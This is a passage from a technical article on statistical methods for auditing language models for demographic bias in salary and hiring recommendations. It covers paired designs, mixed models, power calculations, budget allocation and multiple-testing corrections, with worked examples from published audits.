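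Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, also performed badly. The Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, did well, as did a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. When the simulated questions came in related groups, only a Bayesian model of the groups gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size. The researchers accept that the usual method works when its assumptions hold, but argue that nobody can easily tell in advance whether a sample is large enough, and that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse in large samples.

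Their simulations do not include salaries, but a salary that is always either $95,000 or $100,000 is equivalent to a pass-or-fail result. If all 40 women's names in an audit receive $100,000, the standard error is zero and the usual confidence interval has no width. Yet if 7% of all such names would get $95,000, a sample of 40 would include none of them about one time in twenty. The true mean for women's names could therefore be $350 lower than the audit suggests. Bayesian methods can avoid this false certainty. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that its Bayesian method worked on tasks that models always or never solved.

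The warning matters less when each name's average covers many biographies, because the averages then take many different values. A t-test also accounts for small samples by using a larger multiplier (2.31 instead of 1.96 for five names per group).

Later work has refined this argument more than it has disputed it. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) likewise warns against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items, but finds that a Bayesian method for paired pass-or-fail data, apparently the one from Bowyer and colleagues, gets worse beyond about 125 items. Arawjo's software does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would report none for an audit with five names per group.

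### Pairing by biography

Pairing removes the variation that both groups share. Suppose that an auditor has B biographies, that average salaries have a standard deviation of s between biographies, and that the correlation between a biography's salary under men's names and under women's names is r. If the auditor sends B biographies under men's names and a different B under women's names, the gap has the variance

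2s²/B

If the auditor sends the same B biographies under both, the variance is

2s²(1 − r)/B

With 20 biographies, a standard deviation of $20,000 and a correlation of 0.99, pairing reduces the standard error from $6,325 to $632, or from 6.3% to 0.63% of a $100,000 salary. Without pairing, the auditor would need 2,000 biographies in each group to match this precision.

The analysis has to use the pairing as well. A paired t-test subtracts the two salaries for each biography and tests whether the 20 differences average zero. An ordinary t-test comparing all the men's salaries with all the women's would include the variation between biographies in the standard error. A true gap of 2% would then be about a third of a standard error, compared with about three standard errors in the paired test on the same data.

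*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* shows how much pairing can help in a real audit. Gao, Jiang and Yan created four pairs of candidate profiles for each of 6,006 job postings. Within each pair, the profiles differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or White. They asked 14 models whether to call each candidate back, yes or no. GPT-4o-mini gave both candidates the same answer in 23,116 of the 24,024 pairs. It called back only the White-named candidate in 381 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 527.

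Only these 908 split decisions provide evidence of a gap. The researchers used McNemar's test, which checks whether the split decisions favor one side more than fair coin tosses plausibly would. For 908 tosses, the difference between the numbers of heads and tails has a standard deviation of √908, or about 30. The actual difference was 146, so the p-value is about 0.000001.

As a share of all pairs, the gap was 0.61 percentage points in favour of Black candidates, with a standard error of about 0.13 points. Ignoring the pairing would have raised the standard error to about 0.46 points and the p-value to about 0.18. An unpaired audit would have needed 13 times as many candidates to be as precise.

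GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White candidates by 2.12 points. Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.01 points, and the other four had no significant gap.

### Resampling whole clusters

The four pairs for each posting are not fully independent, because they share a job and an employer. The researchers allowed for this with a cluster bootstrap. They drew 6,006 postings at random, with replacement, from the original 6,006 and recalculated the gap, repeating this 2,000 times. They used the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. For GPT-4o-mini it runs from 0.35 to 0.87 points, only about 6% wider than an interval that treats the pairs as independent.

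The names are clusters too, since the same names recur across the postings, but the bootstrap did not resample them. Suppose there were 40 names for each race, and callback rates for names of the same race had a standard deviation of 1 point. GPT-4o-mini's standard error would double to about 0.26 points, and its gap would be only 2.3 standard errors from zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap of 0.37 points would no longer be significant. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap would still be almost eight standard errors from zero.

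Bootstrapping by resampling names works badly when there are few of them. With five names per group, a bootstrap interval is about a quarter narrower than a t-interval. If the names' average salaries follow a bell curve, the bootstrap interval contains the true gap in roughly 88% of audits instead of 95%.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the same weakness on existing AI benchmarks. For 100 mathematics problems from ten templates with ten variants each, bootstrap intervals that resampled whole templates contained the true score in 85% of trials, compared with 97% when the problems came from 50 templates. Coverage was 53% for 40 programming tasks from two software projects. With a single project it was zero, because there was nothing to resample.

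Qiu corrected for shared sources with the design effect, a formula from survey research. If each cluster contains m answers, and ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters, then clustering multiplies the variance of a group's mean by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

In the earlier example with 5 names per group and 200 repeats per name, the variance was 9 between names and 25 between repeats. So ρ is 9/34, or 0.26, and the design effect is about 54. Multiplying the naive standard error of 0.26% by √54 gives the correct 1.91%.

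An audit with only five names per group gives a poor estimate of ρ, but the auditor can take the value from an earlier audit with more names. Qiu estimated ρ from separate data and widened the ordinary intervals accordingly, which raised their coverage to between 93% and 98% even for the most concentrated sets of problems. However, a value from one model may be wrong for another. Among 129 AI systems on the programming benchmark, ρ mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073.

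### A mixed model for names and biographies

A mixed model can account for names and biographies at the same time. For name i and biography j, the auditor could write

salary_ij = a + b·woman_i + n_i + v_j + c_j·woman_i + e_ij

where woman_i is 1 for a woman's name and 0 for a man's, and the other terms are:

- a is the mean salary for men's names, and b is the average gap in dollars, which the auditor wants to test.
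- n_i is the amount by which a name's salaries tend to lie above or below the mean for its gender.
- v_j is the effect of the biography on both genders' salaries.
- c_j is the amount by which the gap for one biography differs from the average gap.
- e_ij is the remaining variation.

The software estimates a and b as fixed numbers. It treats n, v and c as random draws and estimates how much each varies. In lme4, a widely used R package, the auditor would enter this model as `salary ~ woman + (1 | name) + (1 + woman | biography)`.

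Nghiem and colleagues used a model equivalent to `salary ~ gender + (1 | biography)`, which omits n and c. Without a name effect, the variation between names becomes part of e, and the reported standard error of the gap is too small by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

With 20 biographies, m is 20. The table below shows how often a significant gap would still appear for a model without a name effect. It assumes that the true gap averages zero and that the remaining variation has a standard deviation of 4% of salary.

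| Standard deviation between names | Correct standard error divided by reported one | False positives at the 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.1 | 8% |
| 1% | 1.5 | 18% |
| 2% | 2.2 | 37% |
| 3% | 2.8 | 48% |

If name effects had a standard deviation of 2%, an observed gap of 1% would have a p-value of about 0.00001 in a model that omits them and about 0.04 in a model that includes them. Nghiem and colleagues compared seven groups with White men in 28 occupations, and 107 of the 196 gaps for GPT-3.5 were significant. If there were no true gaps and names varied this much, the model with name effects would produce about 10 significant results on average, and the model without them would produce about 73. The 107 results are therefore much weaker evidence than they seem, and the paper does not report the variation between names needed to correct for this.

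*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a later audit in a Japanese setting, comes closer to the full model. It gave résumés, language models and pairs of names their own random effects, and controlled for name length because women's names in Japan tend to be shorter than men's. But a random effect for a pair raises or lowers both names' scores equally, so it cancels out of the gap. The model would also need a gap that varies between pairs, like c_j for biographies, to allow for pairs in which the man's name happens to do unusually well.

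Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now recommend mixed models for AI testing more broadly. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, announced in February 2026) distinguishes an AI model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. Estimates of the second have wider confidence intervals, so two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on similar questions in general. Treating names as a fixed factor or as a random factor involves the same distinction.

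The researchers tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. Mixed models and simple averages gave similar estimates of general accuracy, but the mixed models gave narrower intervals. The mixed models also separated differences between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question. The language models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic problems, but they answered individual table problems more consistently than individual logic problems. NIST notes that the extra precision depends on additional assumptions, some of which the analyst can check against the data.

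Those assumptions are hard to check in a small salary audit. With five names per group, the software may estimate the variation between names as zero, and the mixed model then gives the same p-values as a model without names, which are too small. Averaging the salaries for each name avoids this problem if every name appears with every biography, as in the audit by Nghiem and colleagues. With a standard deviation of 2% between names, Welch's t-test on the 40 averages in each group gives the correct standard error of 0.49%. An auditor who wants to generalise to new candidates still needs the full model.

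## How small a gap the sample can detect

Even the right test can miss a real gap if the audit has too few names. The power of a test is the probability of getting a significant result when there is a true gap of a given size. The minimum detectable gap is the smallest true gap for which power reaches a chosen level, usually 80%. An auditor can estimate both before the main audit.

### The factor of 2.8

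Suppose each group has n independent names, with one average salary per name, and these averages have standard deviation s within each group. The standard error of the gap is then s·√(2/n). In a two-sided test at the 5% threshold, an estimated gap is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.

If the auditor could run the audit many times, the estimates would form a bell curve around the true gap. About 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. So for 80% of the estimates to pass the threshold, the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero:

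minimum detectable gap = 2.8 · s · √(2/n)

| Names per group | Minimum detectable gap, s = 5% | Minimum detectable gap, s = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3% | 12.5% |
| 30 | 3.6% | 7.2% |
| 40 | 3.1% | 6.3% |
| 160 | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| 400 | 1.0% | 2.0% |

With 10 names per group, an audit can't reliably detect any gap in the usual reported range of 0.5% to 5%. Rearranging the formula gives the number of names needed per group to detect a given gap, n = 2·(2.8·s/gap)². With s = 5%, detecting a 1% gap takes about 390 names per group. Halving the gap quadruples the number needed, so a 0.5% gap takes nearly 1,600.

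For small samples, the factor should be slightly larger. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, replaces 1.96 and 0.84 with the corresponding values from the t-distribution. With 10 names per group, the factor becomes 2.96, and the minimum detectable gap at s = 5% rises from 6.3% to 6.6%.

The n in the formula is the number of independent names, not the number of answers. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect a model's judgments, collected 8,387 scores but based its power calculation on an effective sample of 870, because the scores came in related groups. The minimum detectable effect is therefore about three times as large as it would be with 8,387 independent scores.

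An estimate smaller than the minimum detectable gap can still be significant. With 40 names per group and s = 5%, the minimum detectable gap is 3.1%, but any estimate above 2.2% is significant. If the true gap were exactly 2.2%, the estimate would be significant only half the time.

### Paired designs

If the auditor sends each biography under both cues and tests the differences, the calculation needs only one quantity, d, which is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. The mean of n differences is d·√n standard errors from zero. Setting this to 2.8 gives

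n = (2.8/d)²

In the main comparison by Keita and colleagues, d ranged from 0.12 to 0.37 across the ten combinations of model and recruiter role. Detecting the smallest of these effects with 80% power would take about 540 résumés, and detecting the largest would take about 57. Their 2,484 résumés were enough to detect a d of 0.056.

Those numbers apply only if the auditor averages as much as Keita and colleagues did. They averaged each résumé's difference between genders over six racial or ethnic groups, which took twelve answers per résumé. An auditor who sends each résumé only once per gender will have noisier differences and a smaller d, and could need up to six times as many résumés.

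### Why significant gaps are often too large

When a small audit finds a significant gap, the estimate is usually too large. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) describes two ways significant results mislead. An error of magnitude is an overestimate, measured by the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. An error of sign is a significant estimate in the wrong direction.

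Suppose that the true gap is 1%, s is 5% and each group has 40 names. The standard error is 1.12%, so an estimate has to reach 2.2%, more than twice the true gap, to be significant. Only about 15% of such audits would find a significant gap, and their estimates would average 2.8%. If a hundred teams ran this audit and only those with significant results published, readers would see about fifteen papers, with an average estimate of nearly 3%.

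The next table shows the same calculation for other sample sizes, again with a true gap of 1% and s = 5%.

| Names per group | Power | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 5.3 | 11% |
| 30 | 12% | 3.2 | 2.6% |
| 40 | 15% | 2.8 | 1.5% |
| 160 | 43% | 1.5 | under 0.1% |
| 400 | 81% | 1.1 | under 0.1% |

Gelman and Carlin conclude that exaggeration of statistically significant estimates becomes a problem when power is below about 50%, and that wrong signs become a problem when it is below about 10%. Averaging only the significant cells of a results table overstates the gap for the same reason.

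Their main example is a survey of 2,972 people, in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents (p = 0.015). Research on sex ratios suggests that any true difference would be well under 1 percentage point, which is too small for a survey of this size to detect reliably. Even if the true difference were a full point, a significant result would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and overstate the difference eightfold on average.

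Strict thresholds reduce false alarms, but the effects that pass them are more exaggerated. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports 52 biases in seven models' decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions, with effects of 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points. The researchers used up to 2,500 pairs of inputs per comparison, but they tested in stages and could stop early once a difference passed a strict threshold. A difference is more likely to pass when chance has enlarged it, so the effects from tests that stopped early are probably somewhat too large.

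*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* (2026) disputes that these calculations are useful for designing studies or interpreting results, and recommends testing against a minimum effect instead. The exaggeration ratio depends on an assumed true gap, and a sceptic can always assume a tiny one. A low-powered test also still has a 5% false-positive rate if its assumptions hold, so low power alone is no reason to dismiss a significant result. These are good reasons not to use the ratio to correct an estimate, but calculating the smallest estimate that could have been significant requires no assumption about the true gap. If that minimum is 2.2% and the audit reports 2.5%, the reported size deserves little trust.

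### Power calculated from the observed gap

After a non-significant result, researchers sometimes calculate the power the test would have had if the true gap equalled the observed one. Hoenig and Heisey (2001) showed in *The Abuse of Power* that the p-value completely determines this "observed power", so a low value only restates that the result was not significant. For a two-sided test based on the bell curve, a p-value of 0.05 always corresponds to an observed power of about 50%, and a p-value of 0.10 to about 38%, whether the audit used 10 names or 1,000.

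*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of whether AI models' forecasting biases spread to people, reports 23% power at its observed effect of 0.023. Its 95% confidence interval, from −0.027 to 0.073, is more useful because it shows that the data fit both no effect and one three times as large. The paper also estimates that 80% power for the observed effect would take about 500 questions instead of 179. But it puts the minimum detectable effect for 179 questions at 0.063. By the usual square-root rule, detecting 0.023 would then take (0.063/0.023)², or about 7.5, times as many questions, which is more than 1,300.

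Low power isn't evidence of bias, either. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) compared student essays written with AI help, with about 20 essays per gender in each condition. With a neutral assistant, the observed difference was 0.22 standard deviations, but the design could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.875. The paper attributes the non-significant result to insufficient power "rather than absent bias", but with so few essays, the result is consistent with either explanation.

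After an audit, an auditor can calculate the minimum detectable gap from the standard error, without using the observed gap. This minimum fairly describes the audit's design, but it is not an upper limit on the true gap. Suppose, in an example adapted from Hoenig and Heisey, that an audit estimates a gap of 2% with a standard error of 1.03%. The result is just short of significance, and the 95% interval runs from about 0% to 4%. If the true gap were 4%, 97% of such audits would find a significant gap, yet the interval still includes 4%.

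### Choosing a target gap and estimating s

The formula needs a target gap and a value for s. The target should be the smallest gap the auditor would want to detect. An earlier audit's significant estimate is a poor target because it is probably exaggerated. If the true gap is 1% and the auditor uses a published estimate of 2.8% as the target, the new audit will have only 50 names per group and will probably not detect the gap.

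Choosing the target effect is partly a matter of judgment. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) planned for an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, which corresponded to a 25% loss of persuasiveness in a pilot. The researchers admit they had "no scientific justification for this number" and chose it because a model that lost a quarter of its persuasiveness would still be very persuasive. Stating the target and the reason for it in advance at least lets readers disagree with the choice.

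A small pilot audit can provide an estimate of s. It should use many names and few repeats of each, because s measures variation between names. The gap found in the pilot is far too noisy to use as the target.

The estimate of s is also uncertain. With 10 names per group in the pilot, the true s could plausibly be from 24% below the estimate to 48% above it. If the estimate is 5%, the formula gives 390 names per group to detect a gap of 1%, but if the true value is 7.4%, detecting that gap takes about 860 per group. A cautious auditor could plan with a value that the true s has only a 20% chance of exceeding, which here is about 5.9% and requires roughly 550 names per group.

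### Dividing a fixed budget

The pilot can also show how to divide the budget between names, biographies, prompt wordings and repeats. The earlier formula for the variance of a gap covered names and repeats. Biographies and wordings each add a term:

variance of the gap = 2·s_name²/N + s_bio²/B + s_word²/W + 2·s_repeat²/T

N is the number of names per group, B the number of biographies, W the number of wordings and T the total number of answers per group. The terms s_bio and s_word describe how much the gap varies between biographies and between wordings. A wording that raises all salaries equally does not affect the gap if the auditor uses it equally often for both groups. The formula leaves out interactions, such as a name that raises the salary with only one biography.

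In an invented example, an auditor can collect up to 2,000 answers per group. The standard deviation of the salary is 3% across names, 2% across biographies, 1% across wordings and 5% across repeats.

| Names per group | Biographies | Wordings | Answers per exact prompt | Standard error | Minimum detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 2.20% | 6.2% |
| 40 | 50 | 1 | 1 | 1.25% | 3.5% |
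| 40 | 50 | 10 | 1 | 0.81% | 2.3% |
| 200 | 200 | 10 | 1 | 0.48% | 1.4% |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.37% | 1.0% |

All five designs use the same number of queries. Rotating ten wordings through the second design lowers the minimum detectable gap from 3.5% to 2.3%. With only one wording, the minimum detectable gap could never fall below 2.8%, however many names and biographies the audit used. An auditor who is testing a single fixed prompt can leave out the wording term.

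The last design may not be feasible, because few groups have 2,000 distinctive first names. Keita and colleagues combined first names with surnames to get between 670 and 1,452 distinct full names per group, but two full names that share a first name are not fully independent.

*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) also derives, for a related estimate, that adding new prompts is better than repeating old ones, provided that obtaining new prompts takes no extra resources. In a 198-question example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), taking ten answers to each question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. By the same formula, taking one answer to each of 1,980 questions would lower it to 4.2 points.

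More answers per biography make sense when biographies are expensive, for example because someone has to check each one by hand. Suppose that preparing a biography costs c and a pair of answers, one for each group, costs p. The best number of pairs per biography is then

√(c/p) · √2 · s_repeat/s_bio

If a biography costs $2 and a pair of answers costs 2 cents, the standard deviations above imply about 35 pairs of answers per biography. The auditor should use a different pair of names for each pair of answers.

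Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tested this kind of planning on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. A pilot showed that most of the variation came from differences between questions, so the plan was to add questions first, then new prompt wordings once the questions ran out. Asking every question three times in the same words gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as the planned design did with the same number of queries. Using every question but only one wording was better, though with many queries its error was still about twice that of the planned design.

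Repeats are more useful when the auditor can't add material. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, split 1,100 answers per model configuration between different programming tasks and repeated runs. They used disagreement between runs to calculate confidence intervals, which were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 configurations, with a median reduction of 31%.

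A small pilot is too noisy to guide fine adjustments, such as collecting more answers for the group whose salaries vary more. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a result by Cai and Rafi that such adjustments can do worse than an equal split of answers when the pilot is small.

### Two hundred answers, spent three ways

In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) compared sampling designs for a bias audit with a fixed number of answers. They asked eight models about 200 statements that express stereotypes, using hundreds of prompt templates that differed in task, role, perspective, sentiment and wording. Each model's reference score was the share of answers that endorsed the stereotype, averaged over 360 of these templates. For each design, they then drew 10,000 samples of 200 answers per model from the existing data and measured how far each sample's score was from the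 reference.

Using one template for all 200 statements gave an average error of 10.63 percentage points. Drawing 200 combinations of template and statement at random reduced it to 1.86 points. A stratified design, which covered all 18 types of prompt evenly, reduced it only slightly further, to 1.75 points. The single template also put a pair of models in the wrong order 21% of the time, compared with about 5% for the other two designs. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from using many templates.

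Rewording the prompt also changed answers more often than repeating it. At temperature 0, the answer changed at least once for 10.5% of model-statement pairs across three equivalent wordings, compared with 6.3% across three identical prompts.

The benefit is probably smaller for a salary audit. Gan and colleagues measured the level of a score, which shifts whenever a template makes a model more agreeable. A salary gap is a difference between two groups that receive the same templates, so much of that shift cancels. The remainder is s_word, which an auditor can measure only by using several wordings.

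### Simulating the audit in advance

The formulas assume that estimates follow a bell curve and that the test behaves as it does in large samples. With three names per group and s = 5%, they give a minimum detectable gap of 11.4%. But a permutation test on three names per group cannot reach the 5% threshold, so it cannot detect a gap of any size.

A simulation avoids this problem. The auditor writes a program that generates artificial salaries with a known gap, adds variation between names and biographies, and rounds to the nearest $5,000. It then runs the planned test on them and repeats the process several thousand times. The share of runs with a significant result is the test's power to detect that gap. Repeating the simulation with larger and smaller gaps shows the gap at which power reaches 80%, and running it with no gap shows whether the test raises too many false alarms.

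The artificial data can also come from a pilot. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) added known effects to an existing design and resampled the remaining variation in two parts, one shared by each team of agents and one specific to each observation. This preserved the correlation within teams and the skew of the errors.

Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, simulated audits to find how many times an auditor should repeat a prompt when counting the brands a model recommends. The audits compared two versions of one prompt on one model and measured differences with Cliff's δ, the probability that a random answer from one version has a higher count than a random answer from the other, minus the probability that it has a lower count.

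| True difference (Cliff's δ) | Power with 5 runs per version | Power with 10 runs per version | Runs needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (0.147) | 1–5% | 7–8% | more than 40 |
| Medium (0.33) | 5–10% | 22–32% | 30 or more |
| Large (0.474) | 15–19% | 43–63% | 15–25 |

The power figures are for the Mann–Whitney test, and their ranges cover different assumptions about the counts. Several published brand audits used five runs, which is too few to detect even a large difference reliably. Detecting one takes about 20 runs according to the formula for two groups, which agrees with the simulation.

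Żatuchin also gives a rule for using a pilot to choose the number of runs per prompt. The number is four times the variance between repeated answers to the same prompt, divided by the variance between prompts. With that many runs, 80% of the variance in the prompts' averages reflects real differences between prompts. For 250 different questions, one or two runs were enough. For five versions of one question about gifts, the rule gave 56 runs, and the data were too sparse to set an upper limit on that number. A salary audit is more like the second case, because its prompts are nearly identical. Following the rule does not guarantee adequate power, because power depends on the size of the gap the auditor wants to detect.

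The paper's first version recommended fixed numbers of runs, but Żatuchin withdrew those recommendations after finding that they were based on synthetic data that had replaced the real study files. All five datasets in the paper come from Żatuchin's research group, and a company affiliated with Żatuchin sells a product that uses the method. The power table does not depend on those datasets being representative, because anyone can repeat the simulation with their own assumptions about how answers vary.

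## Testing many occupations and groups at once

The power calculations so far cover a single comparison, but most salary audits make dozens, one for each occupation, group and model. Each comparison is another chance of a false positive. Suppose a model has no true gap in any of 28 occupations and the 28 tests are independent. At the 5% threshold, the auditor has a 1 − 0.95²⁸, or 76%, chance of finding at least one significant gap, and will find 1.4 on average.

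### Gender gaps in 4 and 12 of 28 occupations

In Nghiem and colleagues' experiment without biographies, the gender gap was significant in 4 of 28 occupations for GPT-3.5 and in 12 for Llama 3. Their paper does not mention a correction for the number of tests. If there were no true gaps and the tests were independent, about 5% of audits would produce four or more significant results, so the count for GPT-3.5 is borderline. Fewer than one audit in 100 million would produce 12 or more.

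The direction of the gaps also differs between the models. GPT-3.5 recommended higher salaries for women's names when the occupation was attorney, DJ or physician, and lower salaries when it was composer. Llama 3 recommended lower salaries for women's names in 11 of the 12 occupations and higher salaries only for poets. Independent false positives would favour men about as often as women, so the 11-to-1 split looks like further evidence of a real gap.

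But the tests are not independent, because the same 320 names appear in every occupation. If the women's names in the sample happen to get low salaries for a reason other than gender, the same will probably happen in many occupations, and several tests will give false positives for the same reason.

Using the same names across occupations leaves the average number of false positives at 1.4 but makes them more likely to occur together. If salaries for the same names had a correlation of 0.5 between any two occupations, the chance of at least one false positive would fall from 76% to about 49%. The chance of four or more would rise from 5% to about 12%, and the chance of 12 or more would be about 1%. Under that assumption, Llama 3's result is still good evidence of a gender gap, but GPT-3.5's is not. The 11-to-1 split adds little evidence, because shared names push the gaps in the same direction.

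A permutation test across names can account for this. The auditor counts the significant occupations after each shuffle, and the p-value for Llama 3 is the share of shuffles with at least 12.

### Three corrections applied to ten p-values

Counting the significant results shows whether there are more than chance would produce, but not which ones are real. To judge which are real, auditors use stricter thresholds. The table lists the p-values from an invented audit of ten occupations, from smallest to largest. Seven are below 0.05.

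| Occupation | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Significant under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.0008 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | Bonferroni, Holm, Benjamini–Hochberg |
| Accountant | 0.0052 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | Holm, Benjamini–Hochberg |
| Teacher | 0.0061 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | Holm, Benjamini–Hochberg |
| Surgeon | 0.012 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| Attorney | 0.027 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
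| Architect | 0.029 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| Dentist | 0.041 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | None |
| Painter | 0.13 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | None |
| Poet | 0.38 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | None |
| Paralegal | 0.74 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | None |

The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, a gap's p-value must be at or below 0.005 to be significant, and only the one for nurses is.

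Holm's procedure starts in the same way but relaxes the threshold after each significant result. The smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/10, the second smallest 0.05/9, the third 0.05/8, and so on. Nurses, accountants and teachers pass. The p-value for surgeons, 0.012, is above 0.05/7, so the procedure stops, and surgeons and all remaining occupations are treated as non-significant.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sets a threshold for each p-value by multiplying 0.05 by the p-value's rank and dividing by the number of tests. The auditor then finds the largest p-value that is within its threshold, which here is 0.029 for architects, against a threshold of 0.030. The gaps for architects and for every occupation with a smaller p-value are significant. This includes attorneys, even though their p-value of 0.027 is above its own threshold of 0.025.

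Bonferroni and Holm keep the probability of at least one false positive at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the false discovery rate at or below 5%, provided that the tests are independent or positively correlated in certain ways. That rate is an average for the whole list, and an occupation that barely passes, such as architects, is more likely to be a false positive than one that passes easily, such as nurses.

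Holm suits a claim about a named occupation, such as that a model underpays female teachers, because the claim is wrong if that one result is false, however reliable the other results are. Holm gives the same protection as Bonferroni and never finds fewer gaps, although Bonferroni is easier to extend to confidence intervals. Benjamini–Hochberg is better for a screening list of occupations to investigate further, where an occasional false lead does little harm. An auditor who chose teachers before seeing any results and tested only them needs no correction.

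Detecting the same gap at a stricter threshold requires more data. With 28 tests, the Bonferroni threshold is about 0.0018, so an estimate has to be at least 3.12 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. With 40 names per group and a standard deviation of 5% between names, the minimum detectable gap rises from 3.1% to 4.4%. Lowering it back to 3.1% would take twice as many names per group.

### Which tests form a family

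All three procedures depend on the number of tests in the family, which is the set of tests that the auditor corrects together. A sensible family includes every test that could have led to the same claim. If the claim is that a model underpays women in some occupation, the family includes the tests for every occupation tested on that model. It also includes the tests on every other model if the claim is that some model on the market underpays women. Tests that the auditor ran but didn't report, such as those with a different prompt, also belong in the family.

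Researchers often correct for multiple testing within only part of an audit. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, compared the advice that three models gave to users with Chilean names, across nine topics and several measures of language. They controlled the false discovery rate within each comparison of word use, but not across topics, models and measures. They therefore treat their main finding, that differences were concentrated in employment advice, as descriptive. They recommend choosing the measures in advance, because an auditor who reports only the significant ones will produce false positives.

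Hierarchical false discovery control is a compromise between correcting each model separately and correcting everything together. In a version by Benjamini and Bogomolov (2014), the auditor first runs one overall test per model and applies Benjamini–Hochberg to those results. The auditor then tests occupations only for the models that passed, with the threshold multiplied by the share of models that passed. This limits the average false discovery rate over the selected models. If two of four models pass, the 5% threshold becomes 2.5%. If the ten p-values above came from one of those two models, the gaps for nurses, accountants and teachers would remain significant, while those for surgeons, attorneys and architects would not.

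### Only 40 of 400 comparisons were about gender

The choice of family of tests matters for the study by Sorokovikova and colleagues. In their salary experiment, a user states a persona, such as "I am a female" or "I am a Hispanic person", and asks what salary to request for a specialist position in Denver in 2024. The experiment covers junior and senior positions in five fields (business administration, engineering, law, medicine and social sciences). The reported salary tests cover four of the study's five models (all except Llama 3.1 8B) and use the 30 answers per combination at a temperature of 0.6.

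The study compared personas only within the same type. Two sexes give one pair, four ethnic groups give six, and three kinds of migrant (expatriate, migrant and refugee) give three. Those ten pairs, in five fields and at two levels, make 100 comparisons per model. Differences were significant in Mann–Whitney tests for 26 comparisons with Claude, 21 with GPT-4o Mini, 34 with Mixtral and 30 with Qwen, or 111 of 400 in total.

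If there were no true differences, a 5% threshold would produce about 20 significant results. The comparisons are not all independent, because each ethnic group's 30 answers are used in three pairs. But even if the pairs within each persona type were always either all significant or all nonsignificant, the count would have a standard deviation of only about 9. The 111 significant results are far too many to be chance, so the models did respond to the personas in these prompts.

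Only 40 of the 400 pairs compare men with women, although some online accounts described all 400 as gender comparisons. The paper does not give a separate total for gender, but its figures mark significant results with asterisks. At a temperature of 0.6, 12 of the 40 gender comparisons are marked: 4 for Claude, 1 for GPT-4o Mini, 5 for Mixtral and 2 for Qwen. Chance alone would produce about 2. The asterisks do not show which gender received the higher salary figure.

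Five of the 12 significant gaps are in medicine, where the gap for the senior position is significant for all four models. None of the eight engineering gaps is significant. *ChatGPT advised women to ask lower salaries than men* (Andrei, 2025) reported that all the models consistently advised women to seek lower salaries, and THWS's announcement used the word "systematically". Twelve significant gaps out of 40 are too few to support either description. The other 28 gaps are not necessarily zero, because 30 answers per persona cannot reliably detect a difference smaller than about 0.7 standard deviations.

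The researchers also ran the experiment at a temperature of 0.1, and the results for individual positions changed considerably. The figures for this run mark 8 of the 40 gender comparisons as significant, including three in engineering. Only four comparisons are significant at both temperatures: senior business and law positions for Mixtral, and senior business and medical positions for Qwen. Temperature may explain some of the changes, but a claim about a single position would need more data.

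The paper does not mention a correction for the salary tests, state their significance threshold or list their p-values, so readers can't apply a correction themselves. The researchers did use a Bonferroni correction in an earlier experiment, in which each model answered some of the MMLU exam questions under different personas. Of 720 comparisons, 5 were significant before the correction and 2 after it. Chance would normally produce about 36 before correction. There were probably fewer because personas changed few answers, and McNemar's test can rarely reach significance when only a few questions are answered correctly under one persona and incorrectly under the other.

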